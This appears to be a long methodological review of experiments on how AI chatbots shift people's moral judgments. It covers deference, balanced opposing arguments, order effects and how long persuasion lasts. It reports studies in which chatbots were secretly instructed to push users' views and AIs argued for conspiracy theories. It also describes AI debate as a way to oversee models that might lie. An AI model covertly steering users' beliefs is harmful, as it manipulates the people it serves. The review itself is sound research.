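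If the published reading is correct, the result may still be compatible with the other two experiments. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the AI chose answers that most people consider unacceptable. Without reasons, such an answer looks like a malfunction. Reasons may make it seem good enough to accept, in which case people could have been deferring to an AI that sounded educated. In the trolley and laptop dilemmas, both answers were respectable, so a recommendation didn't need reasons to be accepted. An experiment could test this explanation by having an AI give both ordinary and shocking verdicts, each with and without reasons.

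### Does a bare verdict work through deference?

People may follow a bare recommendation because they think of reasons for it themselves, so its success is not necessarily a sign of deference, though Landes and colleagues treat it as one. Someone who reads "sell it online" will probably wonder why, and can see the attraction of an extra $100 without the AI's help. The neutral summary in the laptop study even repeated the two prices. Likewise, everyone who judges the bridge dilemma knows that five lives are at stake. If the AI's argument contains only what people would have thought of anyway, adding it won't change much, even if everyone decides entirely based on reasons.

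There is some evidence that people's own arguments can change their views. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI prompted people to explain their arguments for their positions on American policy. This moderated extreme positions on gun regulation more than reflective writing did.

The results for octopus farming could differ from those for the laptop, because most people can't come up with a review of 300 studies on their own, so the AI's reasons would give them something that a bare verdict doesn't. Researchers could also add a group that sees no AI output but is asked to think of the best case for "wrong". If 60% of this group agreed, compared with 66% after the bare verdict, most of the verdict's 18-point effect could come from the thinking it prompts, leaving perhaps 6 points for deference and everything else.

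The results on labels and past performance are also hard to explain by deference, because someone who defers should care whether the adviser is a philosopher or recommends potted plants for a staffing problem. Landes and colleagues reply that people judge each answer separately. That is possible, but if a verdict has the same effect whatever its source, it may only be acting as a suggestion. To test this, a study could show one group the same verdict chosen by a coin toss. If a coin toss that comes up "wrong" shifts people's judgments as much as the AI does, they aren't deferring to the AI in any interesting sense. They might be glad to have the matter settled, as Krügel and colleagues think, or they might be guessing what the researchers want.

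Neither team included a group that received no advice. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues, like their first, therefore can't show how far the advice moved people from what they would otherwise have said. In the laptop study, people answered twice, and some would have changed their answers without any advice. Suppose being asked again moves people 3 points towards generosity. Then the bare recommendation had a 10-point effect, and the squirrels account for only 4 of the 7 points towards generosity in the other group. The 14-point gap between the two groups would remain, so the absurd reasons certainly did worse than no reasons, but it is less certain that they backfired.

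### Is it wrong to defer?

Landes and colleagues call deferring to an AI on moral questions irresponsible. Philosophers have argued for years about deferring to other people on such questions. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* gives an example in which Melanie asks Maggie, who knows a lot about the ethics of eating meat, for her position. Maggie says that eating meat is wrong, and Melanie adopts this belief without asking why. Sarah McGrath thinks something is amiss here that isn't amiss when people defer on ordinary matters, and she takes this as a datum that any theory must explain.

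*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes McGrath's challenge to explain why deferring to a moral expert seems strange. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, an expert should be able to report them like any other facts, and believing her should be no stranger than believing a doctor.

One of the best-known answers, from Alison Hills, is that we should seek moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong, and not just true beliefs. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) also discusses other possible explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that relying on testimony damages a person's character. Hills's argument applies easily to the octopus case. If Marta believes that octopus farming is wrong only because an AI said so, she can't explain why to her brother, and she won't know what to think when someone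 proposes to farm squid.

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge and that understanding is better, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on a reliable adviser, or that people would understand more if they ignored the adviser. This seems right. Marta can believe the AI today and work out the reasons tomorrow, and if she has to order dinner in the meantime, a reliable verdict is better than a guess. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can itself produce understanding when speaker and listener work through a question together. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism about deference but rejects all the major accounts of what is wrong with it, including the one based on understanding. *Doubting Deference* questions whether people's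 unease about deference reveals anything special about morality.

The case for deferring to an adviser depends on the adviser being reliable, which people can't easily check for an AI's moral verdicts. Even when deferring is reasonable, the resulting agreement isn't independent evidence for the verdict.

Philosophers usually discuss pure moral deference, in which the person deferring already knows all the relevant non-moral facts. Marta doesn't know them all, so she may accept the verdict because she assumes the AI knows more than she does about octopus nervous systems, which is closer to trusting a biologist. To isolate moral deference, researchers could give all four groups the same page of facts about octopuses and farming, without attributing it to the AI, and vary only the moral argument and the verdict.

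Researchers could also test for understanding, much as Gajos and Mamykina tested whether people had learned about avocados. After the octopus question, everyone judges two farming proposals that the AI never mentioned. One involves an animal that shows the same signs of sentience as an octopus, and the other involves an animal without a brain. People who understood the argument from sentience should object much more to the first proposal than to the second. If those who saw only the verdict distinguish between the proposals more sharply than the reflection group does, the verdict probably led them to think about sentience for themselves. If they distinguish no more sharply but still call octopus farming wrong more often, deference becomes a more likely explanation.

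## Opposing arguments of equal strength, in balanced order

The AI group in the octopus study read a case against octopus farming but no arguments for it. Its 70% agreement shows how persuasive the AI is when its arguments go unopposed. Agreement was 22 points higher than after unaided reflection, which could be because the arguments were good or because participants saw no opposing ones.

Suppose researchers give another 400 people the same verdict and reasons, along with an equally well-prepared case for farming, and 54% say that farming is wrong. Sixteen of the 22 points then depended on people hearing only one side. The other 6 are within the margin of error. If a larger study confirmed them, they would still be AI influence, but they would have remained after people heard a good opposing case.

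Political scientists have run similar experiments on frames, which present an issue by stressing one consideration over others. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. People who read only about free speech tended to support the rally, and those who read only about the risk of violence tended to oppose it. Those who read about both tended to answer in line with principles they already held. In 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested frames whose strength they had measured beforehand. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. A strong frame had more influence than a weak opposing one even when people saw the weak one more often, and the weak frame sometimes pushed people toward the view it opposed.

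This research applies fairly well to moral questions, since the rally question has no agreed correct answer either. It suggests that people who hear both sides of the octopus question may fall back on values they held before the study, which is close to what a test of independent convergence looks for. It also shows the risk of a token counterargument. If the case for farming is weak, people may end up more opposed to farming than if they had read no reply, and the researchers will report that the AI's verdict survived a challenge.

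### Making two cases equally strong

The most direct way to match two opposing arguments for strength is to pretest each one alone on a separate group. In the octopus study, the AI's reasons raised the share of people who called farming wrong from 48% to 58%. An equally strong argument for farming would lower it from 48% to about 38%. Comparing percentage-point changes works here because opinion starts near the middle. If 90% of people already thought farming was wrong, an argument against it could gain at most 10 points, so researchers would need to compare what share of its initial opponents each argument persuades.

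Researchers should also write both cases in the same plain style, at the same length and with about the same number of factual claims. The number matters because when an AI beat elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it seemed to win largely by supplying more information.

Having one model write both cases keeps the writer's skill constant, but models may argue more persuasively for views they hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models 145 moral and opinion questions several times each, in different wordings, to find out which answers they favoured. The models then debated the questions, with a fifth model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they favoured. But when another model compared arguments by the same debater for both sides, it rated those against the debater's own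 view as clearer and more relevant. Arguments rated higher in quality can apparently be less persuasive, so a pretest should measure changes of opinion as well as ratings of quality.

No human judged these debates, and the AI judge may have already shared the views the debaters were defending. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) raises a related problem with experiments that assign a position to a single AI adviser. An adviser that has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse may be artificially weak. For example, a chatbot that thinks octopus farming is wrong might fill its case for farming with concessions.

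Advocates for each side can catch arguments that the AI left out. The researchers could ask an animal welfare group to approve the case against octopus farming and a fish-farming company to approve the case for it. The company would notice, for example, if the AI had omitted the claim that farming relieves pressure on wild octopuses. Each side will want to make its case as strong as possible, so someone independent has to check the facts in both.

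### Equal effort or equal persuasiveness

Sometimes one side has better arguments. Suppose that in the pretest the case against octopus farming shifts opinion by 10 points and the case for it by only 5, despite the company's best efforts. The researchers could balance the two by cutting the review of 300 sentience studies from the case against. But that review may be the best reason to accept the verdict, and without it they would lose the evidence they were looking for.

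The problem is clearer on a question that most people consider settled, such as the slave trade. No honest editing could make a defence of it as convincing to modern readers as the case against it. The researchers would have to severely weaken the case against, and a 50–50 result would then reflect their editing and provide no evidence about slavery.

The alternative is to match effort. Researchers give both cases the same model, instructions, number of drafts and amount of the advocates' time, and don't adjust for any remaining difference in persuasiveness. If the case against farming is still more persuasive, that is a finding, but it doesn't prove that the case is better, because equal effort in the study doesn't make up for unequal effort before it. If campaigners have been writing against octopus farms for years and the industry has published little, the model will have had more good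 material to learn from against farming than for it. The more persuasive case may also be persuasive because it appeals to a prejudice.

To test whether a verdict stands up to opposition, it is better to match the effort put into each case than to match their persuasiveness, provided the researchers publish the pretest results so that readers can see how far apart the cases were. Matching persuasiveness suits studies of other questions, such as whether the order of the cases matters, where neither case should dominate.

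In the debates judged by a model, the effect of good arguments is hard to separate from the effect of the judge's prior beliefs. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer in about 85% of its decisions on a given question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But the judge would also have been this consistent if one side of each question had the better arguments.

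### Having the AI argue for the contrary verdict

In an opposite-direction test, the same AI argues for one verdict to one group and for the opposite verdict to another. If it can persuade people of either verdict, their agreement is stronger evidence of the AI's influence than of the verdict's merit.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested opposing arguments about American defence spending. They randomly assigned 336 people to a chatbot that favoured higher spending, one that favoured lower spending or a neutral one. All three used the same facts but stressed different values. Compared with the neutral group, people moved towards the position their chatbot favoured. Studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues have also moved people in both directions.

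A third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot for lower spending, and over half of the liberals who talked to the one for higher spending, moved the other way and hardened their original view. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its results warrant some caution because 178 of the 514 people recruited are missing from the analysis. If people were more likely to quit when they disliked their chatbot, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

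Now suppose the octopus study adds a group of 400 to whom the AI argues that farming is not wrong, and 65% of them agree. The AI wins 70% agreement for one verdict and 65% for its contrary, a ratio of 0.70 / 0.65, or about 1.08. To treat this as evidence about octopus farming, a writer has to assume that:

- exactly one of the two verdicts is right, and both start out equally likely
- the AI argued equally well for both
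- people agree with this AI 70% of the time when it defends a right verdict and 65% of the time when it defends a wrong one.

On these assumptions, learning that Marta agrees with the AI raises the odds that octopus farming is wrong from even to 1.08 to 1, or from 50% to about 52%. The doubtful assumption is the last one, that the verdict with more support is right. If that verdict is wrong, the ratio becomes 0.65 / 0.70, or 0.93, and Marta's agreement counts against the verdict she shares with the AI. Either way, her agreement hardly changes the odds. With 400 people per group, the 95% interval for the 1.08 ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.19, so the data don't firmly establish which verdict the AI defends more successfully.

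Everyone in the group read the same argument, so if it contains a persuasive error, that error has misled them together. It would therefore be a mistake to treat their 400 answers as independent evidence. If they were independent, 280 agreements and 120 disagreements would raise the odds to about 9.5 to 1.

### Comparing the ratio with questions that have answers

The ratio can be calculated for factual questions when researchers know the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about the pandemic whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They then had GPT-4o argue for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Of the participants who had disagreed with it, GPT-4o persuaded 74.7% when it was right and 50.7% when it was wrong.

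The table compares these results with the octopus example on two measures, the share of people who agree with the AI at the end and the share of dissenters it persuades. For octopus farming, the dissenters are the people who would have disagreed with the AI after reflecting unaided. Assuming the AI pushes nobody away from its view, it persuades 22 of 52 dissenters when it argues for "wrong" and 13 of 48 when it argues for "not wrong".

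| | Success rates compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus farming, final agreement | 70% for "wrong", 65% for "not wrong" | 1.08 |
| Octopus farming, dissenters won over | 42% for "wrong", 27% for "not wrong" | 1.56 |
| COVID-19 claims, final agreement | 84% when right, 63% when wrong | 1.34 |
| COVID-19 claims, dissenters won over | 75% when right, 51% when wrong | 1.47 |

The two octopus ratios, 1.08 and 1.56, give very different impressions. The AI changes minds much more easily in one direction, but slightly more people started out on the other side, which brings the final percentages close together. The 1.08 measures how much one can learn from hearing that someone who read the AI's case agrees with it, while the 1.56 measures how much more successfully the AI persuades people in one direction than in the other. Researchers should choose between them before they see the data.

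The COVID-19 ratios distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the octopus ratios only distinguish "wrong" from "not wrong". Even a ratio of 1.56 is evidence about octopus farming only if true moral verdicts are easier to argue for than false ones. That may be true, but no one can check it the way they can for the COVID-19 answers.

### Who hears which side

Many persuasion experiments have the AI argue against whatever each person already thinks. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, chatbots argued for a higher minimum wage to people who opposed it and against one to people who supported it. This gives everyone room to change their mind, but opponents and supporters hear different cases. If the AI converts more opponents than supporters, its case for the higher wage may be stronger or the opponents may be easier to persuade.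 An opposite-direction test should therefore assign the direction at random, as Wise and colleagues did, ideally within each group of people who gave the same first answer.

Tamura and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue against each person's first judgment. Their 130 participants (56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over) judged the diverting and pushing versions of the trolley problem. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing a counterargument, read it aloud and judged again.

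| Reversed their judgment | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 23% | 39% |
| Pushing the man | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance, although older adults shifted their ratings significantly further when the choice was to divert the trolley. Only 12% of the older adults had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the students, so the novelty of the chatbot may have contributed.

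No group received the same counterarguments from a person. As Tamura and colleagues acknowledge, any coherent argument might have had the same effect, whoever or whatever wrote it. The experiment also doesn't show which verdict is easier to argue for, because the counterarguments in the two directions drew on different considerations, and the reversal rates combine people who switched from approving of the sacrifice to disapproving with people who switched the other way. At first 65% approved of diverting the trolley and 27% approved of pushing the man, so the mix differs between the two rows.

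### AI debates before human judges

Some AI safety researchers want to use opposing arguments to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. These researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer.

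The COVID-19 experiment was of this kind. Its 68 participants judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. A lone adviser was especially harmful to participants with mainstream views, who went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. The sceptics also did somewhat better with debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

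*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short speeches, and the researchers swapped the order of the speeches in half of the debates. Among people who read a debate and were then questioned on the same point, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

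The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may be regression to the mean. The final gap of about 9 points between debate and consultancy could also be chance, since each group had fewer than 100 people. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence that debate helps.

Neither result transfers directly to octopus farming. Accuracy is meaningful only when there is an answer key, and the COVID-19 debaters could cite sources that bore on whether a claim was true. A debater on octopus farming can likewise expose a false claim about wild fisheries. But two debaters who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much an octopus's suffering matters, and neither can settle that disagreement by exposing a false claim.

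Researchers can still measure how often people change their answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, people switched in 35–38% of consultancies and 24–28% of debates. A similar result on a moral question would show that an opponent makes it harder for one AI to talk people out of their views, but not that the views they kept were right.

The debaters also need firm instructions to disagree. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise move towards a shared position. On a moral question, two copies of a model might well agree that "it depends on the welfare standards", and participants would never hear the strongest case for either side.

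### The order of the arguments

In the 2025 debates on moral and opinion questions, when the debaters took turns, the model acting as judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first and had the last word, so this may have been a real advantage in argument and not just an effect of order.

The order in which people see moral cases also affects their judgments, even if they are experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. It also seemed to affect which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

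The follow-up gave expertise and careful thought a better chance to reduce the effect of order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting a trolley at 3.2 if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, but order affected their ratings just as much.

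Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no less affected by the order of the cases. Among the 99 whose pairs of ratings the researchers compared, 26% rated both cases the same when diverting came first, and 56% did when it came second. But the follow-up did not replicate the effect on general principles. In the earlier study, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order accepted the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the other order. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

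These experiments changed the order of cases, not of arguments. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may judge flipping the switch more harshly to be consistent, and two arguments about octopus farming don't create that pressure in the same way. The results still suggest that researchers can't get rid of order effects by recruiting experts or asking people to think carefully.

Researchers can counterbalance the order instead. With two cases, a random half of the participants read the case against farming first and the other half read it second. Suppose 50% of those who read it first say "wrong", and 58% of those who read it second do. The average is 54%, the figure given earlier for the group that read both cases. A study that always put the case against farming second would have reported 58%.

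Four arguments can be ordered in 24 ways, but four orders are enough to put each argument in each position once. Let A and B be arguments against octopus farming, and C and D arguments for it.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each argument also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once, so if C is especially damaging right after A, that sequence occurs in only one of the four groups. Each side's arguments come last in two groups.

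Counterbalancing gives neither side the better position overall, but order still affects individual answers. In the two-case example, if everyone who is sensitive to order follows the case they read last, order decides the answers of 8 people in every hundred. Half of them read the case against farming last, so 4 of the 54 who say "wrong" would have said the opposite if they had read the cases in the other order. Nobody can tell which 4, because each person reads the cases in only one order. Even identical percentages in the two orders wouldn't rule out order effects, since people swayed by the first case could cancel out people swayed by the last. Researchers can put the cases side by side and let people go back and forth, which may weaken the effect, but people will still read one case first.

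## Asking people again weeks later

Suppose Marta ticks "wrong" on a survey a minute after chatting with an AI. Her answer may reflect a good mood, a feeling that it would be rude to disagree with such a polite chatbot, or a guess about what the researchers hope to find. If they ask her again four weeks later, the mood will have passed, and she probably won't still feel that disagreeing would be rude. Her guess may also influence her less, but only if she has forgotten it or doesn't connect the two surveys.

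Asking people again weeks later can't remove AI influence that lasts. If the AI's argument about octopus sentience convinced Marta and she still accepts it a month later, her second answer depends on the AI as much as her first did. The reflection group therefore has to answer the second survey too, and researchers need to look at both groups' percentages as well as the gap between them.

| | AI group | Reflection group | Gap |
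|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| Four weeks later, if the AI group falls back | 57% | 48% | 9 points |
| Four weeks later, if the reflection group catches up | 70% | 61% | 9 points |

The gap shrinks to 9 points either way. But in the last row, more of the people who never saw the AI's argument now agree with its verdict, so independent convergence has risen from 48% to 61%. If they hadn't asked a chatbot about octopuses in the meantime, that would be the more interesting result.

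### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and the other from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, a computer assigned each person to one of the chatbots, and they discussed every dilemma with it before judging again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

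The scoring method, called process dissociation, separates concern for rules from concern for consequences. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does enough good that the two principles conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify it, so both principles reject it. For each person,

consequence score = share of unjustified harms rejected − share of useful harms rejected

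rule score = share of useful harms rejected / (1 − consequence score).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten useful ones has a consequence score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a rule score of 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86. Counting only how many useful harms people accept would not distinguish those who care about saving lives from those who don't much mind hurting anyone.

The table gives the averages after the researchers put the scores on a common scale, where 1 is about one standard deviation.

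| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later | Share of the shift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score, rule chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Consequence score, consequence chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 81% |

Each chatbot shifted people's views in its own direction, and most of both shifts remained weeks later. Lyu and colleagues suggest that shifts towards consequences last longer, because only the fall in the rule score was statistically significant. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16, and by a rough calculation the difference could easily be due to chance.

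The study can show that the chatbots moved the two groups' judgments apart, but not how far either chatbot moved people from where they would have ended up, because no group judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot. The gap between the groups faded more than the table suggests. For the rule scores, it fell from 0.90 standard deviations straight after the conversations to 0.53 two weeks later. For the consequence scores, it fell from 0.98 to 0.73.

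The second study did include people who judged the dilemmas alone. Its 274 American participants then rated 11 proposed policies, which the chatbots had not discussed, on 7-point scales. The rule chatbot raised people's rule scores, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with 10. The policies had no common political leaning and included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The largest drop in agreement was 0.52 points, for abortion rights. Lyu and colleagues think that people who focus on rules would rather leave things as they are than risk doing something wrong. The consequence chatbot had no significant effect on any policy through the consequence score.

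These figures estimate how much the chatbots changed policy ratings by changing moral scores. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the scores, so a trait such as general caution could make people reject both harmful acts and new policies. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether the effect on policy ratings lasts.

### Pushing high ratings down and low ratings up

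In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could make the same person stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. For four of the acts, participants then spent five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. They rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

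| Average immorality rating | First | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would make them drift anyway. The control items already averaged close to the middle, so their upward and downward drift would largely cancel out and leave their average nearly unchanged.

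Teng and colleagues respond to this in their supplement by separating the control items rated above 5 from those rated below. Neither group changed significantly right after the conversation, but the items the chatbot had argued about did, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the control items rated above 5 fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The items the chatbot had argued down stayed at their lower ratings, and they conclude that the persuasion lasted.

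This doesn't show whether the effects last. If ratings also fell within two weeks for high-rated acts that nobody argued about, the difference between those acts and the persuaded items shrank. Measuring a lasting effect requires comparing how far each set's ratings fell from first to last, and the supplement doesn't make that comparison.

The drift formula from the section on baselines shows roughly how much chance could change these ratings. Suppose ratings drift towards 5.6, about the average of the control items. Drift alone would then lower 7.48 to 6.81 if first and last ratings correlated at about 0.64, which is quite possible for single ratings two weeks apart. It would raise 3.19 to 4.67 only if they correlated at less than 0.4. So the lasting shift towards strictness is harder to explain by drift than the one towards leniency, though it comes from only 26 people.

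The abstract also describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings could be due to chance, and drift would produce such growth anyway. The chatbot's overall effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved had disappeared by the follow-up.

### Why a lasting verdict may still be wrong

Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that gave opposite advice about the same dilemmas. One argued from consequences for sacrificing one person to save several, and the other argued from rules against it. Each moved people towards its own verdict, and most of both shifts remained two weeks later. The two verdicts on a given case can't both be right, so at least one of the lasting shifts was towards error, unless neither verdict is better than the other.

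So Marta's continued agreement after a month is weak evidence that octopus farming is wrong. An opposite-direction test might have left her just as convinced that it isn't. Persistence would be evidence for a verdict only if true moral verdicts lasted longer than false ones, and no one can check whether they do.

AI can persuade people of falsehoods even on factual matters. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. A later correction undid the false persuasion, which suggests that researchers testing views on octopus farming could also show people the best opposing case at the follow-up and see how many keep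 their view.

### How fast persuasion fades

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the evidence on a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. The researchers asked one set of participants again after ten days and after two months, and the original article reported that the effect "persisted undiminished", as quoted by Nieman Lab.

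*Science* has since published an expression of concern about the article's data, a notice that warns readers while the editors investigate. According to Phelan's summary of the notice, the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The team says its corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. It released the corrected data in September 2026 and wrote in the accompanying abstract that the effect "remained" at two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

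Other teams' results strongly support the immediate effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after the AI dialogue, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

Most persuasion by AI seems to fade faster than the conspiracy result suggests. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British people's policy opinions remained after a month. Several of the same researchers also ran the contest between AI and elite debaters. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted its participants, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders'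 effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Velez and colleagues asked participants again after a shorter interval of three weeks. Before the main experiment, some participants had discussed social media with a chatbot that secretly presented it favourably, and others with a balanced chatbot. The groups differed by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 when asked again.

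*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) is an exception. This 400-person study tested whether talking with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The estimated effect was the same size after 14 days, but the margin of error was wide enough that the effect could have shrunk or grown by half. Becoming more willing to doubt oneself is also different from adopting a verdict.

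| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Accepting that one may be wrong | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

These studies used different models and questions, so their results don't form a single curve. But the two on British policies suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people kept losing about 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost none would be left after ten months.

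If the AI's 22-point influence in the octopus study faded to 40% of its original size in a month, the gap would be about 9 points, and researchers would need about 500 people per group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it faded to 15%, the gap would be 3.3 points, and they would need about 3,600 per group.

Some people may have agreed out of politeness, while others were convinced and then forgot why, so the part of the change in opinion that fades doesn't measure insincerity. Marta, for example, might forget the review of 300 studies and return to what she thought before.

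### People who don't come back

Some participants never answer the second survey. This doesn't bias the results if the dropouts are a random selection, but people who disliked the chatbot's verdict may be less willing to return. Suppose nobody in the octopus study changes their mind during the month. In the AI group, 80% of the 280 people who agreed with the verdict return, but only half of the 120 who disagreed. That leaves 224 who agree and 60 who don't, so measured agreement rises from 70% to 79%. In the reflection group, 75% of both sides return and agreement stays at 48%. The gap between the groups therefore appears to grow from 22 to 31 points.

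Similar overall return rates, here 71% and 75%, can hide differences in who returns, so researchers should also check whether people who return gave the same first answers as people who don't. They can correct for any differences by weighting the answers. In this example, counting each returning person who agreed on the day as 1.25 people and each one who disagreed as 2 restores the original 70% agreement. Weighting fails if people stay away because of something that happened after their first answer, such as a change of mind.

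A more cautious method is to calculate the worst cases. If all the missing people in the AI group now disagreed, agreement would be 56%, and if they all agreed, it would be 85%. For the reflection group, the figures are 36% and 61%, so the true gap could be from −5 to 49 points. That range is too wide to be much use, which is a good reason to spend money on getting people to return.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that similar shares of people returned after AI and human conversations, and the AI's advantage over the human persuaders remained after reweighting and a calculation of bounds. Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of 160 people over three waves and analysed only those who finished. Teng and colleagues lost six of 53 and found no significant differences between them and the rest in first ratings, age or gender. Comparing how far the chatbot had moved the two groups would be more important.

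### What people see and remember in between

Over a month, some participants may ask ChatGPT about octopuses on their own. By the earlier formula, if 20% of the reflection group encounter the AI's argument before the second survey, a true gap of 9 points will be measured as 7.2. People in the AI group may also read more about the subject, perhaps because the conversation made them curious. If so, what they learn is part of the AI's influence, since they wouldn't have looked otherwise.

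At the end of the second survey, researchers can ask whether people have read about the topic since the first, but they shouldn't drop everyone who has. If the chatbot made people curious, dropping them would remove more people from the AI group than from the other group, and different kinds of people. News, such as a report that a country has banned octopus farms, is less of a problem because it would reach both groups.

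People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent. Lyu and colleagues used the same 20 dilemmas each time and consider two weeks long enough to limit this. That is plausible for 20 dilemmas, but someone who has spent ten minutes discussing a single topic, such as octopuses, will probably remember what she said.

Researchers can check this as the Solomon design does, by skipping the same-day question for a random half of each group. If the gap after four weeks is 9 points among people who answered on the day and 5 among those who didn't, answering may have helped fix the AI's verdict in people's minds. But detecting a difference that small would take a very large study.

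### The size of demand effects

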